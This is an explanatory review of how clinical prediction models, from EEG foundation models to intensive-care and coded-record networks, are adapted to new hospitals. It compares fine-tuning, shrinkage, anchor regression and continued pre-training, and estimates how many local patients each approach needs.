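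A model that works well with head-only tuning may not be a good choice for full fine-tuning. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), the ranking of EEG foundation models changed substantially between the two, and under full fine-tuning a task-specific baseline network did about as well as the foundation models. A published head-only ranking is therefore of little use to a hospital that plans to update all the weights.

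Retraining a model that is already in use can also make it worse. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which a model that predicts death lost 9 to 39 percent specificity after retraining. This can happen when doctors treat the patients whom the model flags and some of them survive. The new data then make those patients look low-risk, although they survived only because of the alarm.

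Researchers can limit overfitting by penalising weights that move far from the source. Londschien and colleagues do this for linear models with the formula

target loss + α × (squared distance between the new weights and the source weights)

The target loss is the model's error on local patients, and training finds the weights that minimise the sum. A very large α keeps the source model unchanged, and α = 0 gives a model fitted to local data alone. In Bayesian terms, the source model is a prior guess at the weights, and α sets how much to trust it. Londschien and colleagues choose α by five-fold cross-validation on the local patients. They split the patients into five parts, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each part and each candidate α.

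Decision trees have no weights of this kind, so Londschien and colleagues adapt them differently. Their source model is a sequence of 1,000 small trees. Each tree sorts patients by a few yes-or-no splits, such as whether creatinine is above some level, and adds a value to the patient's score depending on the leaf (final group) where the patient ends up. To adapt the model, they keep every split, send the local patients down the trees and compute the best new value for each leaf from those patients. The updated value is

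d × old value + (1 − d) × new value

where the decay rate d lies between 0 and 1. If the old value is 0.10, the new one 0.30 and d = 0.8, the leaf gets 0.14. Each tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, so the update runs through them in order. Leaves that no local patient reaches keep their old values, which helps when data are scarce. Cross-validation chooses d, and d = 1 returns the source model.

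Keeping the splits reduces the number of patients needed, because estimating a leaf's value takes fewer patients than finding the right place to split. But it limits how far the trees can adapt. The typical creatinine level in the Chinese children's database is about half that in eICU. A split that usefully separates American adults may put nearly all the children on one side, and changing the leaf values cannot make that split separate them.

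### A toy model of when mixing helps

Shrinkage combines estimates from the source data and the local data. A toy model with invented numbers shows how this can help and how it can go wrong. A model's error here is the average squared gap between its predictions and the best possible predictions. The source model's error is B = 0.01, however many local patients there are. The local-only model's error is V = 20/n, where n is the number of labelled local patients. This is roughly the error of a linear regression with 20 coefficients when the noise in the outcome has a variance of 1. The two errors are equal at n = 2,000, so the source model's local equivalent is 2,000 labelled patients.

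Suppose that the hospital averages the two predictions, with weight w on the source model and 1 − w on the local-only model. If their errors are unrelated, the mixture has error

w² × B + (1 − w)² × V

This is smallest at w = V / (B + V), where it equals BV / (B + V). Since V / (B + V) and B / (B + V) are less than 1, this minimum is below both B and V, so the best mixture always beats the source model and the local-only model. The table compares the best mixture with one that always weights the two models equally, with errors in thousandths.

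| Local patients | Source model | Local-only model | Best weight on source | Best mixture | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 52.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

With a well-chosen weight, mixing never does worse than either model alone. With equal weights, it does worse than the unchanged source model below about 667 patients and worse than the local-only model above 6,000, but beats both in between. The adaptation threshold and the crossover point therefore appear in the toy model only because the weight is wrong.

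The penalty α has the same role as w. For a linear model whose inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the penalty formula gives the source weights a share of α / (α + n). In the toy model, the best α is 2,000 at every n, so the source model is as informative as 2,000 local patients.

In practice, the hospital has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. With 25 patients and an event rate of 10%, only two or three patients have the event, so cross-validation can easily choose a weight far too low. This is probably a large part of why adapting a model on very few patients can do harm.

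The toy model also assumes that adaptation can reach the local-only model by setting w to 0, which neither head-only tuning nor trees with fixed splits can do. If the frozen part of a network leaves an error of 0.003 that no head can remove, the local-only model overtakes it by the time the hospital has about 6,700 patients. In the toy model, transfer can therefore do worse than local-only training because the weight is badly chosen or because the model cannot change enough. Real errors may not follow 20/n, and the source and local-only models may make similar mistakes, which would reduce the gain from mixing them.

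### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training updates all the weights by continuing the original pre-training task on the target's own unlabelled data. Guo and colleagues resumed next-code prediction on local patient records for up to 10 million steps, stopping early if performance on held-out patients had not improved for 15,000 steps. They then froze the network and trained a head on labelled patients as before.

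Continued pre-training updates as many weights as full fine-tuning but learns from far more data, because a hospital has many more unlabelled records than labelled ones. SickKids had data on up to 1.6 million patients, with 100 million coded events. Guo and colleagues also pre-trained networks of the same design from random weights on each hospital's data, and found that continuing from the Stanford model gave similar performance with 60 to 90% less patient data. A hospital first has to convert its records to the common format that the Stanford model accepts, which takes considerable work.

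The training can also overwrite useful structure from the source, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Better reconstruction of the signal need not mean better classification, either. Xiong and colleagues found that in EEG models the weight changes that improve reconstruction often conflict with those that improve classification. The risk of harm is probably greatest when the target is a single person. *NeuroTTT* warns that self-supervised updates to all the weights can harm a network that already works well across people, especially if the new person's EEG is noisy or unrepresentative.

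### Different channels and different labels

All these methods require the local data to match the model's input and the local categories to match its output. A network built for 12 ECG leads and five diagnoses cannot directly process a 19-electrode EEG dataset with two diagnoses. The simplest fix is to replace the first and last layers, but the new layers start from random weights and must be trained on the few local labels.

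*Repurposing Foundation Model for Generalizable Medical Time Series Classification* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes FORMED, a design that adds very small new parts to TimesFM, a model pre-trained to forecast general time series. FORMED runs the frozen TimesFM network on each channel separately, so it can handle any number of channels. It then adds a learned list of numbers, the channel embedding, to each channel's output to mark where the signal came from. Each class has several learned lists of its own, called label queries. A shared attention layer compares these queries with the signal and gives each class a score.

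Huang and colleagues trained the shared layer on five ECG and EEG datasets with about 340,000 samples, then froze it. Adapting the model to a new dataset requires training only new channel embeddings and label queries, about 0.1% of the parameters. With 12 channels, five classes and 16 queries per class, that is 92 vectors, regardless of recording length.

This was tested on two small ECG datasets that were not among the five. The comparison model used the same frozen TimesFM base with an ordinary head trained for each dataset. FORMED did better with at least 64 learned queries per class on one dataset and at least 16 on the other, and worse with fewer. These numbers do not count labelled patients. A hospital would have to choose the number of queries without seeing the test results, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. One of the datasets is also labelled by whether a person is standing,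 walking or jumping, not by diagnosis.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues designed *MedSpaformer* to work on new tasks without a new head. The network compresses each recording, whatever its length and number of channels, into a fixed number of summary vectors. A frozen medical language model converts a written description of each class, such as "abnormal ECG", into a vector, and the prediction is the class whose vector best matches the recording's. Because the network doesn't learn a separate output for each class, new classes need only new descriptions, and the model can run on a new task with no target labels.

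Models pre-trained on other datasets score low without labels from the target dataset. The table compares their F1, averaged over classes, with that of models trained on the target's full training set. TUSZ is the Temple seizure collection. The first column of scores uses the best of three pre-training sources, so it is slightly higher than a hospital could expect.

| Target | No target labels | 5 labels per class | Full training set |
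|---|---|---|---|
| TUSZ, seizure or not | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.852 |
| TUSZ, four seizure types | 0.515 | 0.577 | 0.901 |
| PTB-XL, four classes | 0.285 | 0.253 | 0.583 |
| PTB-XL, five classes | 0.230 | 0.259 | 0.562 |

Guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no task, so the score in the first row is barely better than chance. Pre-training on heart data gave a higher score for detecting seizures than pre-training on epilepsy data (0.517 against 0.470), but the difference is probably noise.

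The five-label column is an easier test than it looks, because Ye and colleagues pre-trained the network on the same collection with its other set of labels, then froze it and trained a new head. For example, they pre-trained on PTB-XL with four classes before testing on it with five. The patients, machines and recording conditions stayed the same, and only the categories changed. The results show whether a network can learn new categories, but not how it would perform at a new hospital.

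### Updating one model at twelve centres

Few studies compare updating methods on one model across many hospitals. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, using a model that predicts in-hospital death among critically ill patients aged 65 or over. They tested it at 12 centres in the United States, Austria, South Korea and China, then compared recalibration, incremental training (further training the existing model on local data) and retraining.

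The model had an AUROC of 0.804 to 0.864 in the American and Austrian groups before adaptation, 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Duan and colleagues recalibrated it in two ways, which improved the predicted probabilities across the centres. Platt scaling fits an intercept and a slope, while isotonic regression fits any rising step curve and so needs more data. Incremental training improved performance at most centres. Retraining helped most where the model had transferred worst, raising the AUROC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China.

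Even after retraining, the score at the Chinese site was about 0.77, lower than every American and Austrian result for the unadapted model. The low score may therefore be partly due to patients whose deaths are harder to predict, or to too little local data, rather than to the transfer.

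## Intensive care: how many local patients are needed

Duan and colleagues compared ways of updating a model at twelve centres. A hospital choosing between such methods also needs to know how many local patients each one needs. Intensive care is a convenient setting for studying this because the labels come straight from the record, so the number of patients a unit has already treated limits how much labelled data the hospital has.

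### Nine databases, each in turn the target

Londschien and colleagues made the most thorough estimate so far of how many local patients are needed, using about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases. They treated six as the core, and when one of these was the target, they trained the source model on the other five. They expected the remaining three to be very different from the core, so they used them only as targets, with a source model trained on all six core databases.

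The last two columns of the table count the patients who have usable labels for each task.

| Database | Origin | Stays | Patients, kidney injury | Patients, circulatory failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (core) | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | 115,994 | 29,671 |
| MIMIC-IV (core) | Boston, 2008–2022 | 93,679 | 54,670 | 30,149 |
| MIMIC-III, older part (core) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 34,154 | 18,996 | 8,032 |
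| HiRID (core) | Switzerland | 33,586 | 13,572 | 24,809 |
| SICdb (core) | Salzburg | 27,115 | 17,534 | 19,802 |
| AUMCdb (core) | Amsterdam | 22,897 | 17,037 | 8,129 |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 28,150 | 17,319 | 3,138 |
| PICdb | Chinese children's hospital | 13,516 | 5,472 | 10,341 |
| Zigong | China, suspected infections only | 2,583 | 2,125 | 1,872 |

The models predicted severe kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours. They also predicted blood creatinine 24 hours ahead and blood lactate 4 hours ahead. The inputs were 100 to 200 summaries of the patient's recent past, such as the average, minimum and trend of each vital sign. Londschien and colleagues mainly used sequences of 1,000 shallow decision trees, but also ran linear models.

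They set aside 15% of the patients in each database for testing. From the rest they drew subsets of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more patients, and repeated this 20 times with different patients. On each subset they trained a local-only model and also adapted the source model, by re-estimating the trees' leaf values or by using the shrinkage formula for linear models. They chose all the settings by cross-validation within the subset, so the patient counts include every label the method used, unlike the counts of Guo and colleagues, which exclude validation patients.

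The thresholds come from the median of the 20 results. If the median adapted model only just matches the source model, adaptation did harm in about half the draws. A hospital has only one draw and cannot know whether it is one of the harmful ones, so a cautious hospital would wait for rather more patients than the adaptation threshold before adapting.

### Three regimes

Londschien and colleagues use these thresholds to define three regimes. In the domain generalisation regime, below the adaptation threshold, a hospital should not even use its few patients to choose between candidate models. The domain adaptation regime runs from the adaptation threshold to the crossover point, and the data-rich regime lies beyond the crossover point.

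Five of the six core databases (Amsterdam, eICU, HiRID and the two Boston databases) gave broadly similar results. For these, the source data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients (the local equivalent) and added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available (the crossover point). Results for the sixth, Salzburg, were closer to those for the Chicago hospitals. The most extreme target was the Chinese children's hospital, where the source data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate.

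The Amsterdam database has 19,993 patients from 14 years, or about 1,400 a year. A unit of that size would take one to ten years to collect 1,500 to 15,000 patients and 7 to 35 years to reach the crossover point. By then its oldest records would come from a different era of care, which would add another distribution shift. For most single hospitals, the choice is therefore between the unchanged source model and an adapted one.

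A crossover point of 10,000 patients is often measured, but one of 50,000, at the upper end of the range, is mostly extrapolated. No database has 50,000 training patients for circulatory failure. The largest, MIMIC-IV, has about 25,600 after the test patients are removed. For kidney injury, only eICU has at least 50,000. Beyond the available data, Londschien and colleagues extended the performance curves with a smooth function that assumes performance can only improve as patients are added.

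Two of the five databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston hospital. Londschien and colleagues kept only the older part of MIMIC-III to avoid an overlap, but when either database was the target, the source data still included the same hospital in another period. Their figures may therefore overstate the value of the source data to most hospitals, which would not be represented in it.

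### What anchor regression adds

Adaptation needs local patients, but anchor regression is meant to make the source model transfer better before any are available. It assumes that some relationships in the data hold in every hospital while others depend on local policy. For example, vasopressors raise blood pressure everywhere. Their use also predicts death, because doctors give them to the sickest patients, but how strongly depends on how readily doctors at that hospital prescribe them. A model that relies on this policy-dependent relationship tends to overestimate risk in some hospitals and underestimate it in others.

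Anchor regression penalises that pattern during training on the source databases. It minimises

total squared error + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of [number of observations × (average error)²]

The average error is signed, so overestimates and underestimates within one database cancel out. With γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ pushes the model towards an average error of zero in each database.

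Suppose there are two source databases with 1,000 observations each. Model A has a total squared error of 1,000, but on average it predicts 0.1 too high in one database and 0.1 too low in the other. Model B has a total squared error of 1,060 and no average error in either. Ordinary regression selects A. With γ = 5, anchor regression adds (5 − 1) × 1,000 × 0.1² = 40 to A's score for each database, bringing it to 1,080, so it selects B. Model B is somewhat less accurate on the source data but depends less on any one database.

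For linear models, a theorem supports this. If the new hospital differs from the source databases in the same directions as those databases differ from each other, but by more, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over differences up to a size set by γ. Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, which have no such guarantee.

With tree models, the squared error for creatinine fell by about 1% in eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% in the children's hospital. Learning curves are nearly flat at these sample sizes, so a local-only model needs many more patients to gain even 1%. In MIMIC-III, it would need around twice as many local patients to match the improved model. The same was true of linear models in eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. The children's hospital had the largest reduction in error, but this was worth few extra patients because a local-only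 model there needed fewer than 100 patients to match the source model.

A hospital may not get all of these gains, because they depend on a good value of γ, which a hospital without labels has to guess. The usual way is to leave out each source database in turn and see which γ works best on it. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which suited the core databases but were too small for the three unusual ones. Prior knowledge is not much help either, because the best γ depends on other settings. In linear models, it became about ten times smaller when the ordinary penalty on the weights was made ten times stronger. Once a hospital has some labelled patients, it can choose γ by cross-validation along with the other settings.

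Still, this is a better result than Rockenschaub and colleagues got with their five training methods. It also seems fairly robust to the choice of label for the data's origin. Anchor regression could still help when Londschien and colleagues replaced the database label with diagnosis codes, even though these codes break one of the method's assumptions because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay.

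### What a much larger source is worth

Instead of improving the training method, researchers can use more source data. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* for pooling intensive-care data from many hospitals and countries. The same group then built ICareFM (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025, *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*) and trained it on over a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the United States, several European countries and China.

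ICareFM is pre-trained to predict the time until an event. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these events as measurements crossing a physiological threshold. Many intensive-care outcomes, such as circulatory failure, are combinations of such crossings, which is probably why ICareFM can predict a new outcome without any labels for it.

ICareFM's developers found a scaling rule for unadapted use: four times as much source data improves performance about as much as twice the local data would. The local equivalent therefore grows with the square root of the source data. Londschien, who worked on both projects, reports with colleagues that ICareFM's unadapted performance was worth several thousand local patients. Suppose the figure is 5,000 for a source of 650,000 stays. The rule then gives:

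| Source stays | Worth in local patients |
|---|---|
| 650,000 | 5,000 |
| 2.6 million | 10,000 |
| 10.4 million | 20,000 |
| 94 million | 60,000 |

No public collection of intensive-care records reaches that last scale, so more source data alone will not make an unadapted model match one trained on a very large local database. The boosted trees were far simpler and had less source data, yet their local equivalents were of similar size. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable because each depends on the local-only model used for comparison.

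Moritz Fuchs of the Bosch Health Campus in Stuttgart evaluated ICareFM on seven prediction tasks at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus. He and his collaborators harmonised the hospital's data with 15 other datasets, for more than 1.1 million stays in all. According to the abstract of a talk he gave in Vienna, published by CAIM (2026), an ICareFM model adapted in stages beat local models trained on over 60,000 stays. If so, the crossover point at this hospital is above 60,000 stays, beyond the range that Londschien and colleagues found for boosted trees.

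That would matter a great deal to large hospitals, which could otherwise expect to do as well on their own. But the abstract gives no scores and omits both the type of local model and the number of local stays used for adaptation. The type of model matters because beating boosted trees trained on 60,000 stays would be more impressive than beating a large network trained from random weights. Fuchs is also an author of the full preprint of *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, which came out in April 2026, so the test was not independent of the model's developers.

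Other recent foundation models also transfer well without adaptation. Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE on 127,332 patients from one Massachusetts health system, and without retraining it matched a supervised baseline on MIMIC-IV and beat it on eICU. Such a comparison does not show how many local patients would be needed to train a model that performs as well as either one.

### Pre-trained networks against training from scratch

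A network trained only on unlabelled data cannot predict death until it is also trained on some labelled deaths, so it has no unadapted curve from which to calculate an adaptation threshold or local equivalent. The remaining measure is how many local patients a local-only network needs to catch up with it.

Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, measured this with the Bi-Axial Transformer, a network designed for irregular and often missing measurements. They pre-trained it on two of three databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU) to forecast patients' later measurements from their earlier ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict death on 100 to 9,506 patients from the third, with five random samples at each size. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights, along with an ordinary transformer with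 missing values replaced by averages. The scores are AUPRC in percent.

| Target | Patients | Full fine-tuning | Head-only fine-tuning | Same network from scratch | Ordinary transformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1,000 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| MIMIC-III | 5,000 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| MIMIC-III | 9,000 | 43.6 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 27.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1,000 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 13.1 |
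| MIMIC-IV | 5,000 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 9,000 | 38.8 | 32.2 | 38.4 | 18.9 |
| eICU | 1,000 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| eICU | 5,000 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| eICU | 9,000 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 31.6 | 14.6 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest score in every row. On MIMIC-III, the pre-trained network did as well with 1,000 patients as the scratch network with 5,000, so pre-training replaced about 4,000 labelled patients. On MIMIC-IV, the pre-trained network's lead shrank to 0.3 points at 9,000 patients, which is less than the variation between samples, so the scratch network probably catches up near that number. On eICU, the pre-trained network was still 3.6 points ahead.

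The advantage was reliable only above about 500 patients. At eICU's death rate of 5.5%, a sample of 500 contains about 27 deaths, which is few for adjusting every weight in a network, as full fine-tuning does.

Head-only fine-tuning leveled off much sooner. On MIMIC-IV its score rose by only 5 points between 1,000 and 9,000 patients, while a network trained from scratch gained 12. Training from scratch scored higher from 3,000 patients on MIMIC-IV and from 5,000 on eICU. This is expected, because the rest of the network is frozen and extra labels improve only the head. A hospital that tried just head-only fine-tuning on 5,000 patients might wrongly conclude that pre-training no longer helped.

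On MIMIC-III, the network trained from scratch never matched head-only tuning. Jagd and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pre-training data, which was largest for that target, at 277,000 samples. Another possible reason is patient overlap. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and overlap in time, which is why Londschien and colleagues discarded part of MIMIC-III. Unless Jagd and colleagues did something similar, the pre-trained network may have been trained to forecast on some of the patients it later classified. The eICU rows are the cleanest test of transfer to new hospitals, and they show a smaller advantage for pre-training.

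Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pre-trained a transformer on 57,726 stays from a single hospital, recorded in MIMIC-IV, by hiding parts of each record and training the network to fill them in. They then trained it on 18 labelled tasks from the same database, including death, length of stay, organ failure and the start of ventilation. Because the model had already been trained on labels, they could run it without adaptation on HiRID, on eICU and on P12, a public set of 11,667 American stays. The average AUROC was about 0.65.

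That is poor, and the smaller range of measurements at the target hospitals is unlikely to be the only reason. When Jang and colleagues cut the inputs within MIMIC-IV from 951 kinds of event to 72, the unadapted model kept much of its performance. The change of hospital presumably caused most of the remaining drop in performance.

A small amount of local data recovered most of the lost performance. With 1% of HiRID, about 315 stays, the AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of each long record the model read. PULSE-ICU's adaptation threshold on HiRID is therefore below 315 stays. This AUROC is an average over many tasks, and some of them had very few positive cases. At HiRID's rates, 315 stays include about 18 deaths and 8 patients who need a transfusion in the prediction window.

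On HiRID and P12, fine-tuning on 30% of the data beat training the same network from scratch on all of it. That is about 9,500 stays against 31,500 for HiRID, and 3,500 against 11,700 for P12. These counts are slightly high because Jang and colleagues held out some stays for validation and testing. Fine-tuning on 30% did not beat training from scratch on eICU, where 30% is about 38,000 stays and training from scratch used up to 127,549. By the figures of Londschien and colleagues, a database of that size is well into the data-rich regime.

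### Why the thresholds differ

An adaptation threshold depends mainly on how good the source model is before adaptation. PULSE-ICU was trained on data from one hospital and transferred badly, so almost any local data improved it. A source model trained on five or six databases is harder to improve, and adapting it to a small, unrepresentative sample can easily make it worse. A low adaptation threshold may therefore only mean that the unadapted model was weak.

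The local equivalent is the number of local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match the transferred model. It depends on how much the new hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, which is separate from how hard they are to predict. Londschien and colleagues found that errors varied far more between databases than between methods, because some units' patients are harder to predict. A high error at a new hospital therefore does not show that a model has transferred badly. If a local-only model would need 10,000 patients to do as well, the transferred model has transferred well.

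Patient counts are also not directly comparable across databases, because the number of samples per patient varies. In the lactate task, eICU has 2.7 samples per patient and Salzburg has 22.5, so 1,000 patients in Salzburg provide about eight times as many samples. Samples from the same patient contain overlapping information, so the gain is less than eightfold, but a local-only model should still learn faster per patient there. This may explain some of Salzburg's apparent dissimilarity, but it cannot explain the kidney-injury results, because the two databases have similar numbers of samples per patient for that task.

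The task also affects how fast a local-only model learns. A model that predicts creatinine learns from every creatinine measurement, while a model that predicts a rare event learns mostly from the few patients who have one. This may help explain the figure of 100 patients for the children's hospital, which comes from the two tasks that predict a level. The children's creatinine is also much lower than adults', so a model trained on adults starts with a large error that a handful of local patients can correct.

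The choice of local-only model can move a threshold more than any of this. Jagd and colleagues found that with 5,000 eICU patients, head-only tuning lost its lead over the Bi-Axial Transformer trained from scratch, but with 9,000 it was still 15 points ahead of the ordinary transformer. The pre-trained model was the same in both comparisons, so a researcher who reported only the weaker baseline, the ordinary transformer, could claim a crossover point far beyond the data.

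When there are few patients, large networks trained from random weights are generally a weak baseline, and boosted trees are often a stronger one. For predicting deaths in eICU, Jang and colleagues quote a benchmark in which boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.857 and an AUPRC of 0.360. PULSE-ICU, fine-tuned on eICU, reached 0.864 and 0.359, so its pre-training gave almost no advantage over the trees there. On HiRID it scored 0.927 against 0.844 for the trees, a large gain, although Jang and colleagues warn that cohorts and inputs differ between studies. Lyu and colleagues cite the same benchmark as finding that the choice of dataset, cohort and preprocessing often mattered more than the choice of model.

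Comparisons that use several baselines are therefore more useful to a hospital than those that use only one. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* makes such a comparison with data from Dresden's university hospital and MIMIC-IV, testing models of different complexity on death, length of stay and readmission with varying amounts of data.

A hospital with a few thousand past patients can also plot the first part of the curves itself, using repeated random subsets of its own records and boosted trees as the local-only model. This would show its adaptation threshold and perhaps its local equivalent. The crossover point will usually require more patients than the hospital has, but a hospital that has not reached that point does not need to know exactly where it is.

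## Coded health records: how many labelled patients are needed

Intensive-care databases hold a few hundred measurements that most patients have, which suits boosted trees. Coded records from the rest of a hospital are much sparser. When Guo and colleagues turned each patient's record into counts of codes, they got about 30,000 columns at SickKids and 80,000 in MIMIC-IV, most of them zero for any one patient. A hundred labelled patients are too few for a model to learn which columns matter. But hospitals have far more records than labels, and a network can learn from the unlabelled records which codes tend to occur together.

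### Learning from the next code

The network reads a patient's codes in date order and, at each position, gives every possible code a probability of coming next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the code that did come next. If that code is a dialysis session, the penalty is 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 1% and 0.7 if it gave it 50%. The next code is already in the record, so nobody has to label anything. To predict the dialysis, the network has to detect signs of failing kidneys in the earlier codes, and a small head can later use the same signs to predict other outcomes, such as death.

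Some codes are easy to predict because patients with chronic diseases receive the same ones at visit after visit. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* notes that these repeated codes can inflate a model's scores if the evaluation does not separate new diagnoses from old ones.

A next-code model can also make predictions without a head. It generates possible futures for a patient, one event at a time, and the share of futures that contain a death is the predicted risk of death. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of such models with up to a billion parameters. Without task-specific labels, Comet generally matched or beat supervised models on 78 tasks. Most studies that count labels use a frozen network and a head instead.

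### What shared codes lose

A model trained at Stanford can use records from Toronto only if both hospitals use the same codes. Guo and colleagues therefore converted both target databases, SickKids and MIMIC-IV, to OMOP, a common format for health records. The Stanford model still drops any code outside its large but fixed vocabulary, so it processed 50.9% fewer coded events at SickKids and 30.9% fewer in MIMIC-IV than networks with vocabularies built from the local records.

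The alternative is a small vocabulary of broad categories that every hospital can fill. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, used this approach to move a model from MIMIC-IV, which holds records from a Boston hospital, to the University of Chicago. They replaced each laboratory result with a test name and a number from 0 to 9 showing which tenth of the Boston hospital's values it fell into. Potassium measured in whole blood and in serum got the same code, although comparing the two can help a doctor tell a dangerously high level from a false reading. Thyroid tests had no category. Because the ten bands come from the Boston hospital, a result in its top tenth may be fairly ordinary at a hospital with sicker patients.

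### The Stanford model with 2 to 1,024 labels

Guo and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how few labels a model of coded health records can need. They studied 37,960 inpatients at SickKids, with a median age of 7, and 44,055 adults in MIMIC-IV, with a median age of 56. The model predicted eight yes-or-no outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal blood results (low glucose, low sodium, high potassium, low platelets and severe anaemia). It predicted readmission at midnight on the day of discharge and the other outcomes at midnight on the day of admission.

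For each outcome, they trained heads on 2 to 1,024 labelled patients, with 20 random draws at each size. Half of the patients in each draw had the outcome if the hospital had enough such patients. The local-only model was LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree method, trained on the same patients' code counts. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight outcomes.

| Hospital | Labelled patients | Boosted trees | Stanford model, frozen | Stanford model after continued pre-training |
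|---|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids | 16 | 0.575 | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| SickKids | 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| SickKids | 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| SickKids | All (about 27,000) | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| MIMIC-IV | 16 | 0.559 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| MIMIC-IV | 128 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1,024 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| MIMIC-IV | All (about 31,000) | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

With 128 labels, a model that had continued pre-training on the hospital's unlabelled records did almost as well as boosted trees trained on all the data. It scored 0.005 lower at SickKids and 0.009 lower in MIMIC-IV, where it needed 1,024 labels to match the trees. Guo and colleagues conclude that 128 labels are enough to match them.

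Without the continued pre-training, the Stanford model did not perform as well as trees trained on the full data, even with 1,024 labels. In MIMIC-IV, trees trained on the same 1,024 patients performed as well as the Stanford model. The figure of 128 therefore applies only to a hospital that can also continue pre-training the model on its own unlabelled records.

The count of 128 also leaves out the full-sized validation sets, which held about 5,700 patients at SickKids and 6,600 in MIMIC-IV. Finding 64 patients with a rare outcome can also be hard. Only 92 of the SickKids inpatients had low sodium, so a training set with 64 of them contains practically every case outside the validation and test sets. For that outcome, "fewer than 1%" of the training examples hold nearly all of the information. This matters less when the label comes from a laboratory result than when a doctor has to read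 the chart.

The averages also depend heavily on a few outcomes. With all the labels at SickKids, the adapted model scored 0.957 for low sodium and the trees scored 0.783. This outcome accounts for almost half of the adapted model's average lead, but the test set had only about 14 patients with low sodium. For long stays, by far the most common outcome, the trees did better at both hospitals (at SickKids, they scored 0.866 and the adapted model 0.839).

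The trees may also have been a weak baseline at the smallest label counts. At SickKids, their score rose only from 0.573 with 8 labels to 0.586 with 32, then reached 0.704 with 64. Guo and colleagues tried only trees with up to 100 or 300 leaves, settings suited to large datasets. A plain logistic regression on a few well-chosen inputs might have done better with 16 patients.

Results for an earlier model, Med-BERT, show that the measured benefit of pre-training depends on the model used for comparison. Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2021) pre-trained Med-BERT on diagnosis codes from 28 million patients at American hospitals and clinics, by hiding codes and having the network fill them in. They then fine-tuned it to predict heart failure in people with diabetes, and pancreatic cancer, including in a separate database of insurance claims. With small training sets, it could do as well as a deep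 network without pre-training that was trained on ten times as many patients. However, Guo and colleagues report that Med-BERT needed 200 to 1,000 labelled examples per task to outperform logistic regression.

The 200 to 1,000 labels for Med-BERT and the 128 for the Stanford model measure different things. Med-BERT needs 200 to 1,000 labels to overtake a simple local model trained on the same labels, so a hospital with fewer would do better with the simple model. By that measure, the Stanford model was ahead of the boosted trees with only two examples. With 128 labels, it matches what the trees achieve with tens of thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute Med-BERT's slow start to its design, since networks trained to predict hidden codes tend to do poorly with few labels. Fine-tuning probably also contributed, because it adjusts more weights than fitting a head.

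### How many unlabelled records it takes

Much of the saving in labels may depend on unlabelled local records, so it matters how many a hospital has. Guo and colleagues repeated the continued pre-training with between 0.1% and 80% of each hospital's records, then trained heads on all the labels. At SickKids, using 1% of the records (more than 10,000 patients) gave no improvement, with a score of 0.876 against 0.880 for the Stanford model without continued pre-training. The score rose to 0.884 with 5% of the records and 0.898 with 40%. A hospital with only a few thousand records should probably skip continued pre-training.

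The 60 to 90% reduction in pre-training data comes from the same experiment. Continued pre-training on 10% of the SickKids records or 40% of the MIMIC-IV records was not significantly worse than pre-training a local network from scratch on all of that site's records. It still scored slightly lower, with 0.887 against 0.900 at SickKids and 0.844 against 0.850 in MIMIC-IV. Both fractions amount to roughly 100,000 patients or more.

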